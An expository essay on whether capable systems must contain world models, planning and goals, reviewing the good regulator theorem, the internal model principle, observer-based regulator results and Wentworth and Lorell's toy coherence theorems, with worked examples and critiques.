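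In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that the definition is also too generous at the other extreme, since a regulator that simply copies a very complex system's state to its output would still count as a model. This can happen because the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby's diagram shows the regulator responding to the disturbance, but their mathematics describes it by the probability of each action given the state of S.

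A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. If "right" and "too cold" changed places throughout the table, the same actions would still give the lowest entropy, but they would chill the plants every day. The post *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* judges the main result correct but trivial, which seems fair, since it amounts to saying that a regulator with full information gains nothing by acting at random.

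Conant and Ashby list many possible meanings of "model" and remark that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. They believed their definition picked out a case worth stating. But that definition relates actions to states and puts no condition on how the regulator computes its actions, so a lookup table satisfies it as well as a planner does.

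### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth improves the theorem in stages. He first gives the regulator some input X, such as a thermometer reading, instead of the state itself, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected (average) utility. The regulator's best action then depends on X only through the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given the input. If two inputs lead to the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way.

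Such a regulator acts as if it first worked out the posterior and then chose an action. But this is only behavioural equivalence, which Wentworth did not count when he later stated the conjecture. A heater wired directly to a thermometer could act the same way without calculating any probabilities. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to outcomes that remain partly random even when the state and the action are fixed.

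The last stage of the repair is the important one because it adds a memory. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and must choose its action from M and Y alone. Wentworth's result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to store some of it.
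- The memory holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The tasks are varied enough that for any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions.

Under these conditions, the memory must be equivalent to the posterior, meaning that the possible contents of M correspond one-to-one with the possible posterior distributions over the states of S.

An inspector takes two readings of a machine part and leaves a note for a colleague. The part is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and each reading is right four times in five. After two warnings, the probability of a crack is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. After one warning it is 50%, whichever reading gave it, and after none it is about 6%. The colleague sees only the note and the day's task, which is to decide whether to replace the part. Replacement is worthwhile above a 30% probability of a crack on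 days when it is cheap, but only above 70% on days when it is expensive.

If every day were a cheap day, the note would need only two possible messages, because 94% and 50% lead to the same decision. With both kinds of day, it needs three, because the colleague should replace the part on either kind of day after two warnings, only on cheap days after one, and never after none. The note shouldn't record which reading gave a single warning, because no task requires that information. Its three messages then convey exactly the posterior.

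The general proof works the same way. A varied enough set of tasks forces the memory to distinguish all the different posteriors, and because the memory must also be minimal, it distinguishes nothing else. Wentworth's theorem is therefore much more plausibly about a world model than the 1970 theorem is, and it gives a mathematical reason why success across many tasks should matter. The theorem covers only exactly optimal decisions and exactly minimal memories. A trained network doesn't necessarily have either, so the theorem does not establish one commenter's conclusion on the post that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments.

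A regulator can also store the right information without having a recognisable model. The inspector's three messages could be "94%", "50%" and "6%", or they could be "always replace", "replace on cheap days" and "never replace". Both codes match the posterior one to one, so both satisfy the theorem, but the second is a list of instructions. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has a distinct memory through which everything it learned from X must pass. It proves what that memory contains but doesn't prove that a capable system must have one.

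None of the four conditions restricts how the regulator gets from M and Y to an action. The inspector's colleague could use a table with six rows, one for each combination of message and kind of day, and never compare plans. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a search process. The compression argument might give one, but only if the sizes of both the decision rule and the memory are limited.

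### The integrator

Conant and Ashby considered regulators that react to errors primitive. A cow's brain has a centre that makes the body generate more heat when its blood cools, but the blood has to cool first, so some variation always remains. Yet a controller that reacts only to errors can eventually remove the effect of a constant disturbance completely. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for linear systems in the 1970s, describes what such a controller must contain. Wonham (2018) says informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that a good controller contains a model of whatever process generates the signals it has to follow. The same holds for disturbances it has to cancel.

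The standard example is an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. Suppose a room would settle at 10°C without heating, the target is 20°C, and each unit of heater power raises the settled temperature by one degree. The simplest controller sets the power to k times the current error e. The room then settles where

e = 10 − ke, so e = 10/(1 + k)

The room stays 2 degrees too cold with k = 4 and 0.1 degrees too cold with k = 99. A larger k shrinks the error but never removes it, because this controller heats the room only while there is an error. The lecture notes *PI control* derive the same factor, 1/(1 + k), for a standard class of simple systems, and show that an integrator brings the error to zero.

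In the room, an integrator could start the heater at zero power and add half of the current error to the power at each step. If the room responds at once, the power rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. As the error shrinks towards zero, the heater stays on and its power settles at the level that keeps the error at zero.

The controller needs some memory of this kind. On a colder day the room might need 15 units of power. Once the temperature is right, the controller receives an error of zero on both days, but it must produce 10 units on one day and 15 on the other. Some value stored inside the controller must therefore differ between the two days and stay constant while the error is zero. The disturbance is also constant, so the stored value follows the same law, d(t + 1) = d(t). In this sense the integrator is a model of the outside world. A steadily growing disturbance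 requires a second integrator, and a regular oscillation requires a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

A heater fixed at 10 units would also give zero error on the first day, with no memory of past errors, but it would fail as soon as the weather or the insulation changed. Wonham therefore states two versions of the principle. In the first, a controller that achieves perfect regulation through error feedback must contain an internal model. In the second, perfect regulation that continues when the system's parameters change requires both the feedback and the model. The second version resembles the conjecture's requirement of success across many circumstances.

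The principle comes closer than Conant and Ashby's theorem to a claim about internals, because it concerns what a controller stores and how that changes over time. A controller of any design has to store the number in some form. Even a lookup table indexed by every past error has to store those errors, and anyone could compute the total from them. But the heater has very little agent-like structure. Its world model is one number that stays constant, its goal is the 20 in a subtraction, and it does no search. Wonham calls the kind of intelligence that the principle captures "primitive", and leaves learning and problem-solving for later investigation.

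### How narrow the conditions are

Wonham also proved an abstract version that uses sets of states and rules for updating them instead of linear equations. In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, José Faustino gives the example of a pursuer and a target on a ring of squares. The target moves one square to the right at every step. The pursuer stays put until the target lands on its square, then also moves one square to the right at every step. From then on, the pursuer's position always matches the target's, without the pursuer needing any more information about the target.

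The abstract theorem assumes that the whole system settles into a set of good states and stays there. Within that set, the controller must be autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. The theorem also assumes detectability, meaning that two situations count as different only if they eventually lead to different controller states. It follows that each situation in the set has its own controller state, and that when the environment changes, the controller moves to the state that corresponds to the new situation. If two different situations shared a controller state, an autonomous controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, so by detectability they would not count as different.

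Autonomy is a strong requirement. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many control strategies violate it, including any that must keep a noisy system within a margin of error. If gusts of wind keep cooling the room, the heater has to keep responding, so it is never autonomous. They also show that the usual conclusion, that the controller models its environment, requires each state of the environment to occur with exactly one state of everything else once the system has settled. They find this assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, the controller models the full system, which includes the environment, the thing under control and the controller itself.

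Harwood hoped to adapt the principle into a selection theorem for agent-like structure but decided that this would take a lot of work. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their hands always correspond, so each clock is a model of the other by the theorem's definition. But if someone hits the Brighton clock with a hammer, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before. An autonomous controller's model likewise can't change in response to the world, as an agent's world model should. The theorem also doesn't require the controller to affect anything, or to model the bad states that an agent would have to steer the world away from.

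*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives a stranger example, which Harwood retells. A radioactive rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity declines predictably, so its level shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Combined with the rock's location, this shows whether the current wave is high or low. The rock meets the theorem's conditions and counts as a controller with an internal model of the waves.

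Thobani concludes that neither the internal model principle nor the good regulator theorem is evidence that agents need internal models, because their definitions of a model are too permissive. In Thobani's view, a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system and that an agent can use. This objection is decisive against the good regulator theorem as a test for agents. It is weaker against the internal model principle, because an integrator does use its stored number to set the heater's power.

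### Models in the eye of an observer

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci responded to these difficulties in 2025 by changing what "model" means. They ask when an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about its environment. Each belief is a set of states that the environment might be in, with no probabilities assigned to them.

In their paper on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues show that every model of the control-theory kind also supports an interpretation of this sort. The observer attributes to each state of the controller the belief that the world is in one of the corresponding states. When Faustino's pursuer is on square 5, for example, the belief is that the target is on square 5. These beliefs change over time as a careful reasoner's would, but the reasoning is very simple, because an autonomous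 controller ignores new observations and so they never affect the beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control-theory definition is a special case of theirs, and too restrictive for a general account of what it means for one system to model another.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the autonomy condition and prove a result for every regulator in a deterministic setting. An observer first chooses a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called the regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once inside. The observer can then attribute to each agent state the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the regulating set.

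For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21°C or above, switches on at 19°C or below, and otherwise stays as it is. Suppose also that the observer counts 19 to 21°C as good. The thermostat and temperature can stay in that range forever, cycling through four combined states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. So the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

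These beliefs also change consistently. Someone who believes that the temperature is 19 or 20, and then heats the room by one degree, should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then shows 21, the thermostat switches off, and the observer attributes to it the belief "20 or 21". This is less precise than the evidence allows, but the definition permits forgetting as long as the beliefs never rule out the true state. The theorem's proof generalises this reasoning by showing that the pair never leaves the regulating set exactly when the attributed beliefs update consistently, and that the regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent is always succeeding according to those beliefs.

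The beliefs depend on the observer's choices. If a second observer of the same thermostat counts anything from 18 to 22 degrees as good and uses the largest possible regulating set, "on" becomes the belief that the temperature is between 18 and 21, and "off" the belief that it is between 19 and 22. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because real patterns in the system's behaviour make an interpretation possible.

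Virgo and colleagues also accept that a model may be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so an observer who treats it as an agent must attribute the same belief to it for as long as it holds the door. Under the theorem, it has a model just as a detective does, although the detective's beliefs change with each discovery. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

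The theorem covers every good regulator, so it cannot distinguish agents from other systems that do the same job. If a lookup table keeps the room at the right temperature, an observer can attribute beliefs to each position it reaches in the table. The observer also supplies the goal by choosing the good set, so finding a goal is not evidence that the system represents it. A version more useful to the conjecture would need a measure of how much a system's beliefs depend on its observations. This might distinguish systems that draw conclusions from evidence, such as a detective, from passive ones, such as a doorstop. To rely less on the observer, Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring interpretations numerically or studying all possible boundaries and goals at once, but they leave both for future work.

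## The toy coherence theorems

In the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, an observer decides what counts as success, so attributing a goal to a thermostat reveals very little about it. A coherence theorem limits the observer's freedom by identifying patterns of choice that cannot be optimal for any non-trivial goal of a given kind. A trivial goal gives every outcome the same value, so nothing a system does can be a mistake. Wentworth published two very simple treatments in 2024, the second with David Lorell, because he saw a lot of confusion about what coherence theorems do and don't imply.

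### Checking a cache

A cache is a store of results that a program has already computed. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), Wentworth starts with a program that computes the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The program's running time grows exponentially if it recomputes all the earlier numbers every time, but with a cache it computes each number only once.

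Suppose a fault changes the sixth stored number from 8 to 11. Someone who looks only at the fourth, fifth and sixth entries sees 3, 5 and 11, and knows that something is wrong. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should satisfy. If every group in the Fibonacci cache satisfies its relation and the first two entries are both 1, the whole cache is correct.

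His next cache belongs to a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Each number has a score, and only the final number counts.

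The value of a number at a given time is the best final score the player can still reach from it. Suppose the score is the final number itself, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. With one turn left, the best final numbers from these are 70, 76, 24 and 72, respectively. The value of 23 is therefore 76, and the best move is to 25. A player who chose the largest number available each turn would move to 70 and finish with 72.

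Every entry in a cache of such values has to satisfy the same local condition:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1)

Here V(s, t) is the value of state s at time t, and the maximum covers every state s′ reachable from s in one move. This is a Bellman equation. If the cache gave 25 a value of 60 with one turn left, someone could find the error without looking at the rest of the game. One move from 25 leads to 50, 27, 24 or 76, so the entry should be 76. A player who trusted the faulty entry would move from 23 to 70 and lose four points.

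If the whole cache is coherent and its last entries match the scores, the player can get the best possible final score while looking only one move ahead, by always moving to the next number with the highest cached value.

The scores fix only the entries for the end of the game and don't appear in the equation. If low numbers scored best, or the scores were arbitrary, the values would change, but each earlier value would still equal the highest value one move later. The condition therefore depends on which moves the environment allows, and someone can check it without knowing the goal.

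Wentworth expects many learning systems to keep values of this kind. In Q-learning, a common training method, a neural network learns to estimate them. He thinks people do something similar when, for example, they hear that broccoli is healthy and come to value it. Learned values can also go wrong. If an idea includes the message that spreading it is very important, people may spread it even if that does nothing for their other goals.

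He concludes that a system that acts on an incoherent cache does not maximise any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because a fault in the cache does harm only if it changes a choice. If someone adds 1 to every value for the fifth turn, the cache no longer satisfies the Bellman equation, but the player still ranks the available moves in the same order and plays perfectly.

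The more serious limitation for the agent-like structure conjecture is that the argument assumes a value cache and a system that uses it to choose actions. It gives no reason to think a capable system must contain such a cache. Wentworth acknowledges that this is a lot of structure to assume, and he drops the assumption in the last part of the post.

### Circular choices

Without a cache, an investigator can examine only the policy. A system has a revealed preference for X over Y if it chooses X when it could have had Y. The term implies nothing about the system's internal workings.

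Wentworth uses a standard example of circular preferences. A system that has a cookie always swaps it for a carrot. If it has a carrot, it swaps it for a pizza, and if it has a pizza, it swaps it for a cookie. In each case it could have kept what it had. If these choices are optimal, the values after the swap must satisfy

V(carrot) ≥ V(cookie), V(pizza) ≥ V(carrot) and V(cookie) ≥ V(pizza)

which is possible only if all three are equal. The system cannot be optimal for any goal that distinguishes between the three foods. It could still be optimal for some other goal, such as ending up with food instead of an empty plate.

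The result depends slightly on how one treats ties. Wentworth also considers a rule that a system must choose at random between equally good options. Under that rule, a system that always makes the same choice must strictly prefer it, so each ≥ becomes >. The cookie would then have to be worth more than itself, so no values fit the policy. The later theorem allows a system to break ties in any way.

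### The theorem and its proof

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by Wentworth and Lorell, extends this reasoning to any number of states and steps. The environment is a deterministic MDP, so actions never have random results. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. The only reward is the value of the state reached at the final time T. A policy is optimal if, from every state at every time, it reaches the highest-value final state still reachable.

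According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only for uniform values, meaning that every final state is worth the same. These are exactly the policies that show inconsistent revealed preferences between all the final states, either directly or through a chain of other states.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the main direction in five steps:

1. Suppose the policy is optimal for some set of final values. Work backwards from them with the Bellman equation to find V(s, t) for every earlier state and time.
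2. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest V among those within reach.
3. Suppose two different states can each lead to A or B at time t, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. The first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t), and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t). The two values must be equal.
4. Follow the policy from A to the final state it reaches, X, and from B to the final state it reaches, Y. Since the policy is optimal, X is worth V(A, t) and Y is worth V(B, t). So X and Y are worth the same.
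5. These equalities form chains. If X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chains connect all the final states, the values are uniform.

They only sketch a proof of the other direction. They group together the final states whose values must be equal, then rank the groups by the policy's remaining preferences. They argue that these preferences cannot form a circle, since a circle would be another inconsistency. But they defined an inconsistency as a direct reversal, where the policy prefers A to B in one place and B to A in another. The policy with the three foods never reverses a pair, so it is consistent by their definition, yet with one swap left it is optimal only if all the values are equal. The second part of the theorem is therefore true only if circles of three or more also count as inconsistencies.

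With that correction, a complete proof is short. We draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y whenever the policy ends in X from some starting point where Y was also reachable. The policy is optimal exactly when no arrow leads to a state with a higher value.

If the arrows lead from every final state to every other, all the values must be equal, because values can't rise along an arrow. Otherwise, there is a final state X with no path of arrows to at least one other. We can assign 0 to X and every state the arrows reach from it, and 1 to the rest. No arrow then leads from a 0 to a 1, so the policy is optimal for these values, which are not uniform.

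### What it takes to pass

Take an environment with three states, A, B and C, in which the system can move from any state to any other, or stay where it is, at every step. Here are three policies:

| Policy | From A | From B | From C | Final values for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | A | B | C | All equal |
| Leave C | A | B | A | A and B equal, C no higher |
| Go to A | A | A | A | A at least as high as B and C |

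The first policy is a three-state version of the example that opens Wentworth and Lorell's proof. A system that stays at A when it could reach B or C must value A at least as highly as either. It also stays at B and at C, so it must value all three equally. The second policy stays at A and B but never chooses C, so it is optimal if A, B and C have values of 1, 1 and 0, and its goal could be to avoid C.

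A three-line lookup table implements the second policy: at A, stay; at B, stay; at C, go to A. The table has no world model, does no search and contains no representation of the values 1, 1 and 0. Wentworth and Lorell calculate values backwards from the end in their proof, but the theorem doesn't require the system to do so. The theorem therefore earns no credit by the standard Wentworth set for the conjecture in 2022, which gives none for behavioural equivalence.

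Passing is also very easy in this environment. Only the last move matters, because the system can reach any state from any other in one step. There are 3³ = 27 possible tables for the last move, and a table fails only if it sends the three states to three different places. Six tables do that, so the other 21 pass. With ten states, about 3.6 million of the ten billion tables fail, or 0.04%, so a table filled in at random would almost certainly produce a coherent policy.

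A narrow goal is much harder to reach by accident. Only ten of those ten billion tables send every state to the same final state, so Kwa's premise, that the system steers the world into a small share of its possible states, is far more demanding than coherence. But even a narrow goal doesn't require a complex system here, since "go to A" is a simpler rule than most of the random tables. A maze would require a longer table or some computation, and the toy theorem doesn't limit the size of the table.

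### Why only the final state counts

The theorem depends on giving no reward before the end. Suppose the system that always stays put earns 10 points each time it stays, and that finishing at A is worth 1 point while B and C are worth nothing. Leaving B for A would give up 10 points to gain 1, so staying put is optimal even though the final values are no longer equal. The same method can make any policy optimal, if the reward for each of its actions is large enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

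A reply under Wentworth's post on caches gives a similar result for value functions. Any table of values V, however incoherent, is exactly right for some set of rewards. For a move from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1, the reply sets the reward to V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1), and it also takes the final values from V. When the rewards for a series of moves are added, the intermediate values cancel out, so the total from s at time t, including the final value, is always V(s, t).

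Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, so no field is ruled out. Where there are no charges, fields must obey much stricter equations. Similarly, coherence restricts a system's choices only at a distance from whatever its goal directly rewards. They accept that there could be a few rewards along the way, provided there is plenty of "empty space" between them.

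This connects the theorem to the word "far-away" in Kwa's statement of the conjecture. In the comments on the theorem, Wentworth explains that a utility function that fits a system's behaviour usually concerns mainly details close to the system in time and space. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over things far away. This is a much more substantial claim, though still one about behaviour.

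The emphasis on final states also avoids a common objection to coherence arguments. Writers often illustrate circular preferences with a money pump, a series of trades in which the victim pays a little each time and ends up with what it had at the start. Critics answer that nobody will offer them such trades, or that they would notice and stop. The toy theorem involves no traders, and its systems lose value because they fail to reach better available final states.

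### Nearly optimal policies

Real systems are rarely perfect, but Wentworth and Lorell think people are mostly mistaken to dismiss coherence theorems for this reason, because the theorem extends easily to policies within some margin ε of the optimum. A reversal between A and B then shows that their values differ by at most about ε, rather than that they are equal. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out the exact error term, but one can be calculated from the arrows.

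Suppose the policy's regret is at most ε from every starting point. Values can then rise by at most ε along any arrow. If the arrows connect all n final states in both directions, getting from one state to another takes at most n − 1 arrows, so no two final values can differ by more than (n − 1)ε.

How much this rules out depends on the length of the circles. A system that always stays put has arrows directly between every pair of states, so if A is worth 10 points more than C, the system loses 10 points whenever it starts at C. In the food example, let the cookie be worth 0, the pizza 1 and the carrot 2. The system loses one point when it swaps the carrot for the pizza and one when it swaps the pizza for the cookie, so its regret never exceeds 1, although the best and worst outcomes are 2 points apart. With a circle of 1,001 foods, a system could have a regret of at most 1 even though the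 outcomes ranged over 1,000 points. So a policy can be completely circular and still almost optimal for a goal with large differences between outcomes.

### Goals that are not about the future

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can score whole histories, giving a high score to whatever the system actually does and a low score to everything else. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes illustrates the point with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This wastes money if the customer wants a particular pizza, but not if they don't care about pizza and enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

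Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence is always relative to utility over some specified things, which in their theorem are final states. They think the objection usually comes from not knowing this, but they exempt Shah, who told them he knew the objection was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different point. Shah states his own view in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He thinks coherence theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous. One also has to show that an AI system will be goal-directed, and Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for that which don't rely on coherence.

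The conjecture's premise already includes the missing assumption, because it concerns systems that reliably bring about particular outcomes. But the toy theorem then adds little, since anyone who knows that a system reliably brings about an outcome already knows that it acts as if it valued that outcome. A commenter on the theorem similarly complained that assigning values to final states at the start assumes most of what a coherence theorem ought to prove. Coherence theorems usually start with a set of preferences and derive the utility function from them. The same commenter thought it safe to claim that some utility function represents a system's behaviour, but said the claim that the system looks like a utility maximiser "internally" seemed "murky and un-argued for". Wentworth replied that he starts with the utility function to describe optimisation of something far away, and then asks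 when a system can count as the optimiser. His reply did not address what such a system must contain.

Goals can also mix outcomes with other concerns. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but wants to act with honour along the way. If Bob passes up a dishonest chance to clear his debts, his choices may be incoherent as a pursuit of his final bank balance but sensible given everything he wants. Byrnes points out that people have both kinds of preference and have still invented rocket engines, so steering the future successfully doesn't require exact coherence over future states. But Byrnes accepts that a system that cares only about future outcomes will be better at bringing them about, and expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, though perhaps alongside others.

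### Selection for coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments are relevant if they make goal-directed behaviour more likely, even if they don't rule any behaviour out.

*Agency and Coherence*, a speculative post, describes how selection could produce such a tendency. Its example is a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one kind of situation into another. Some replicators go in circles, and others take wasteful routes. Those whose reflexes never undo one another are more likely to reach situations that help them reproduce, so their reflexes spread. Once there are enough coherent replicators to exploit the others, selection for coherence becomes stronger.

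The strength of the pressure depends on how many resources coherence requires. A commenter on the post compares a coherent agent that needs one unit of time per step with one that needs only 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of its steps. The chance that the faster agent finishes a task without an incoherent move is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which stays above one half for up to 68 steps. By that reckoning, the faster agent usually wins on tasks of that length or shorter, and the coherent agent usually wins on longer ones.

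The argument gives some reason to expect evolution or training to produce coherent behaviour, especially over long periods. However, the replicators that win in the story have coherent reflexes. A reflex is a fixed response to a situation, like a line in the three-line table, so this kind of selection could run for a long time without producing anything that searches or plans.

### Preferences with gaps

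In his post, Thornley disputes a different claim, which had been common in writing on AI safety for about 15 years. The claim is that some theorems show that an agent will sometimes pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them establishes the claim.

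The best-known coherence theorem is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that an agent's preferences over lotteries (options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities) are consistent with maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking dominated strategies to expected utility. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

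Thornley doubts the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and might still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

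A gap could expose the agent to a money pump. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

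In the comments, Shah responded with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. The theorem assumes that the agent never loses money overall on a series of moves that returns to its starting point. Then if the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that it rules out cyclic preferences without showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah himself noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

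By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about the name. Another critic of the post compared its title to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. A further reply defended Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem shows that a system has some property if it avoids harming itself in some particular way. Shah's theorem is a coherence theorem by that definition.

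Thornley's example also matters for the toy theorem, which came out a year later. Suppose an agent with the gap faces three separate situations, each with one final choice. It takes the album over the egg with the dollar, the egg alone over the album, and the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. The final values must then satisfy

V(album) ≥ V(egg + $1) ≥ V(egg) ≥ V(album)

and so all three are equal. If these are the only final states, the theorem puts the agent in the same class as the system that went round in circles with its food. Yet the agent never took an option when it preferred the alternative. In Thornley's terms, it has done nothing wrong.

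Wentworth and Lorell would probably accept this result, since they hold that coherence concerns revealed preferences, and that a system with another kind of preferences still has revealed ones, which may differ. But the result means that failing the toy test doesn't always show that a system is working against itself. The system may have preferences that a single numerical score can't express. The setting also makes Thornley's policy awkward to write down, because the system has no memory apart from the state. When it holds the album, its choice can't depend on whether it once had the egg and the dollar unless the state records the trade.

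### Paths that never meet

Final states that record the past cause a more general problem. One commenter on the toy theorem imagined a building with two prize rooms and two entrances, where both entrances lead through the same hall to the same two rooms. A policy that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door shows an inconsistent preference. But if the final state includes a record of which door the system used, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different final states. The system then never chooses between the same two options twice, so the inconsistency disappears.

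In the extreme case, every route leads to its own final state. The possible states then form a tree, in which paths branch but never meet again, and every deterministic policy is coherent. Such a policy follows one path from the root to a single final state. If that state is worth 1 and all the others 0, the policy reaches it from every state where it is still within reach. From any other state, every final state within reach is worth 0, so no choice there can be a mistake.

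Language models fit this description. If a state is the text so far and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), two different texts of equal length can never become the same longer text. A model that writes three words from a two-word vocabulary can produce eight texts. Whichever one it writes, its choices are optimal for the goal of producing that text. The commenter who raised this under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* found it unsatisfying that every language model counts as coherent, but saw no easy replacement for the environment.

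Byrnes raised the point about trees in response to the later theorem, and Wentworth called it "technically correct". Byrnes considered it fairly harmless in practice. The laws of physics may preserve every detail of the past, so a wish never to use one's little finger again may be equivalent to some absurdly complicated condition on the positions of air molecules on 1 January 2050. But nobody could measure or aim at that condition, and for practical purposes many different routes lead to the same result. For example, an agent that wants a ledger to contain a certain history on that date can do anything it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger.

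This defence works only if an observer describes the world in little enough detail that different paths can lead to the same state. Wentworth maintains that the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time. That is enough to exclude the rewards along the way that make every policy optimal, but the tree has no such rewards, and every policy in it still passes. The observer has less to decide here than in the last theorem, which required choosing the thermostat's goal, but still has to decide which states count as the same.

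### When the state is hidden

Wentworth and Lorell say they call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They could easily add actions with random results, but they say that letting the system see only part of the state "completely destroys the proof".

The second step of the proof fails for the cleaning machine without a location sensor. That step assumes that an optimal policy always moves to the state with the highest value. When the machine is on a clean square, the best move is right from the left-hand square and left from the right-hand one. The machine can't tell which square it is on, so it may move the wrong way even if it makes the best possible use of what it knows.

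Apparent reversals also stop being evidence of inconsistency. The version of the machine that remembers its last move goes left after one "clean" reading and right after the next. An observer who considers only the present reading would see it choose differently in the same situation, although alternating is the best way to cover the floor. To judge its choices, the observer would have to know what the machine remembers and what it could reasonably believe. Ideally, a theorem for this setting would derive both those beliefs and the values from behaviour. It would also have to allow for actions whose purpose is to store information for later. As a starting point, Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving the system a memory separate from the state.

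Nobody appears to have published such an extension since 2024. A later reviewer valued the post mainly as a simple example for explaining what it means for an agent to avoid working against its own goals. Theorems from 2026 do cover hidden state, but they concern world models and memory and don't identify which policies could serve a goal.

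## The 2024 attempt to state the conjecture mathematically

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* introduces a symbol for how agent-like a system's internal structure is. The good regulator theorem and the coherence theorems have no such symbol, so they can't express the conjecture. Altair published the post in April 2024, after leading a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The camp was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem, so Altair instead set out which mathematical objects a theorem would need and how they would fit together, leaving most of them undefined.

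The team's working definition of agent-like structure keeps the usual three parts and also specifies how they work together. The world model starts with uncertainty about which world it is in and updates its probabilities as observations arrive. A planning module selects candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome is best.

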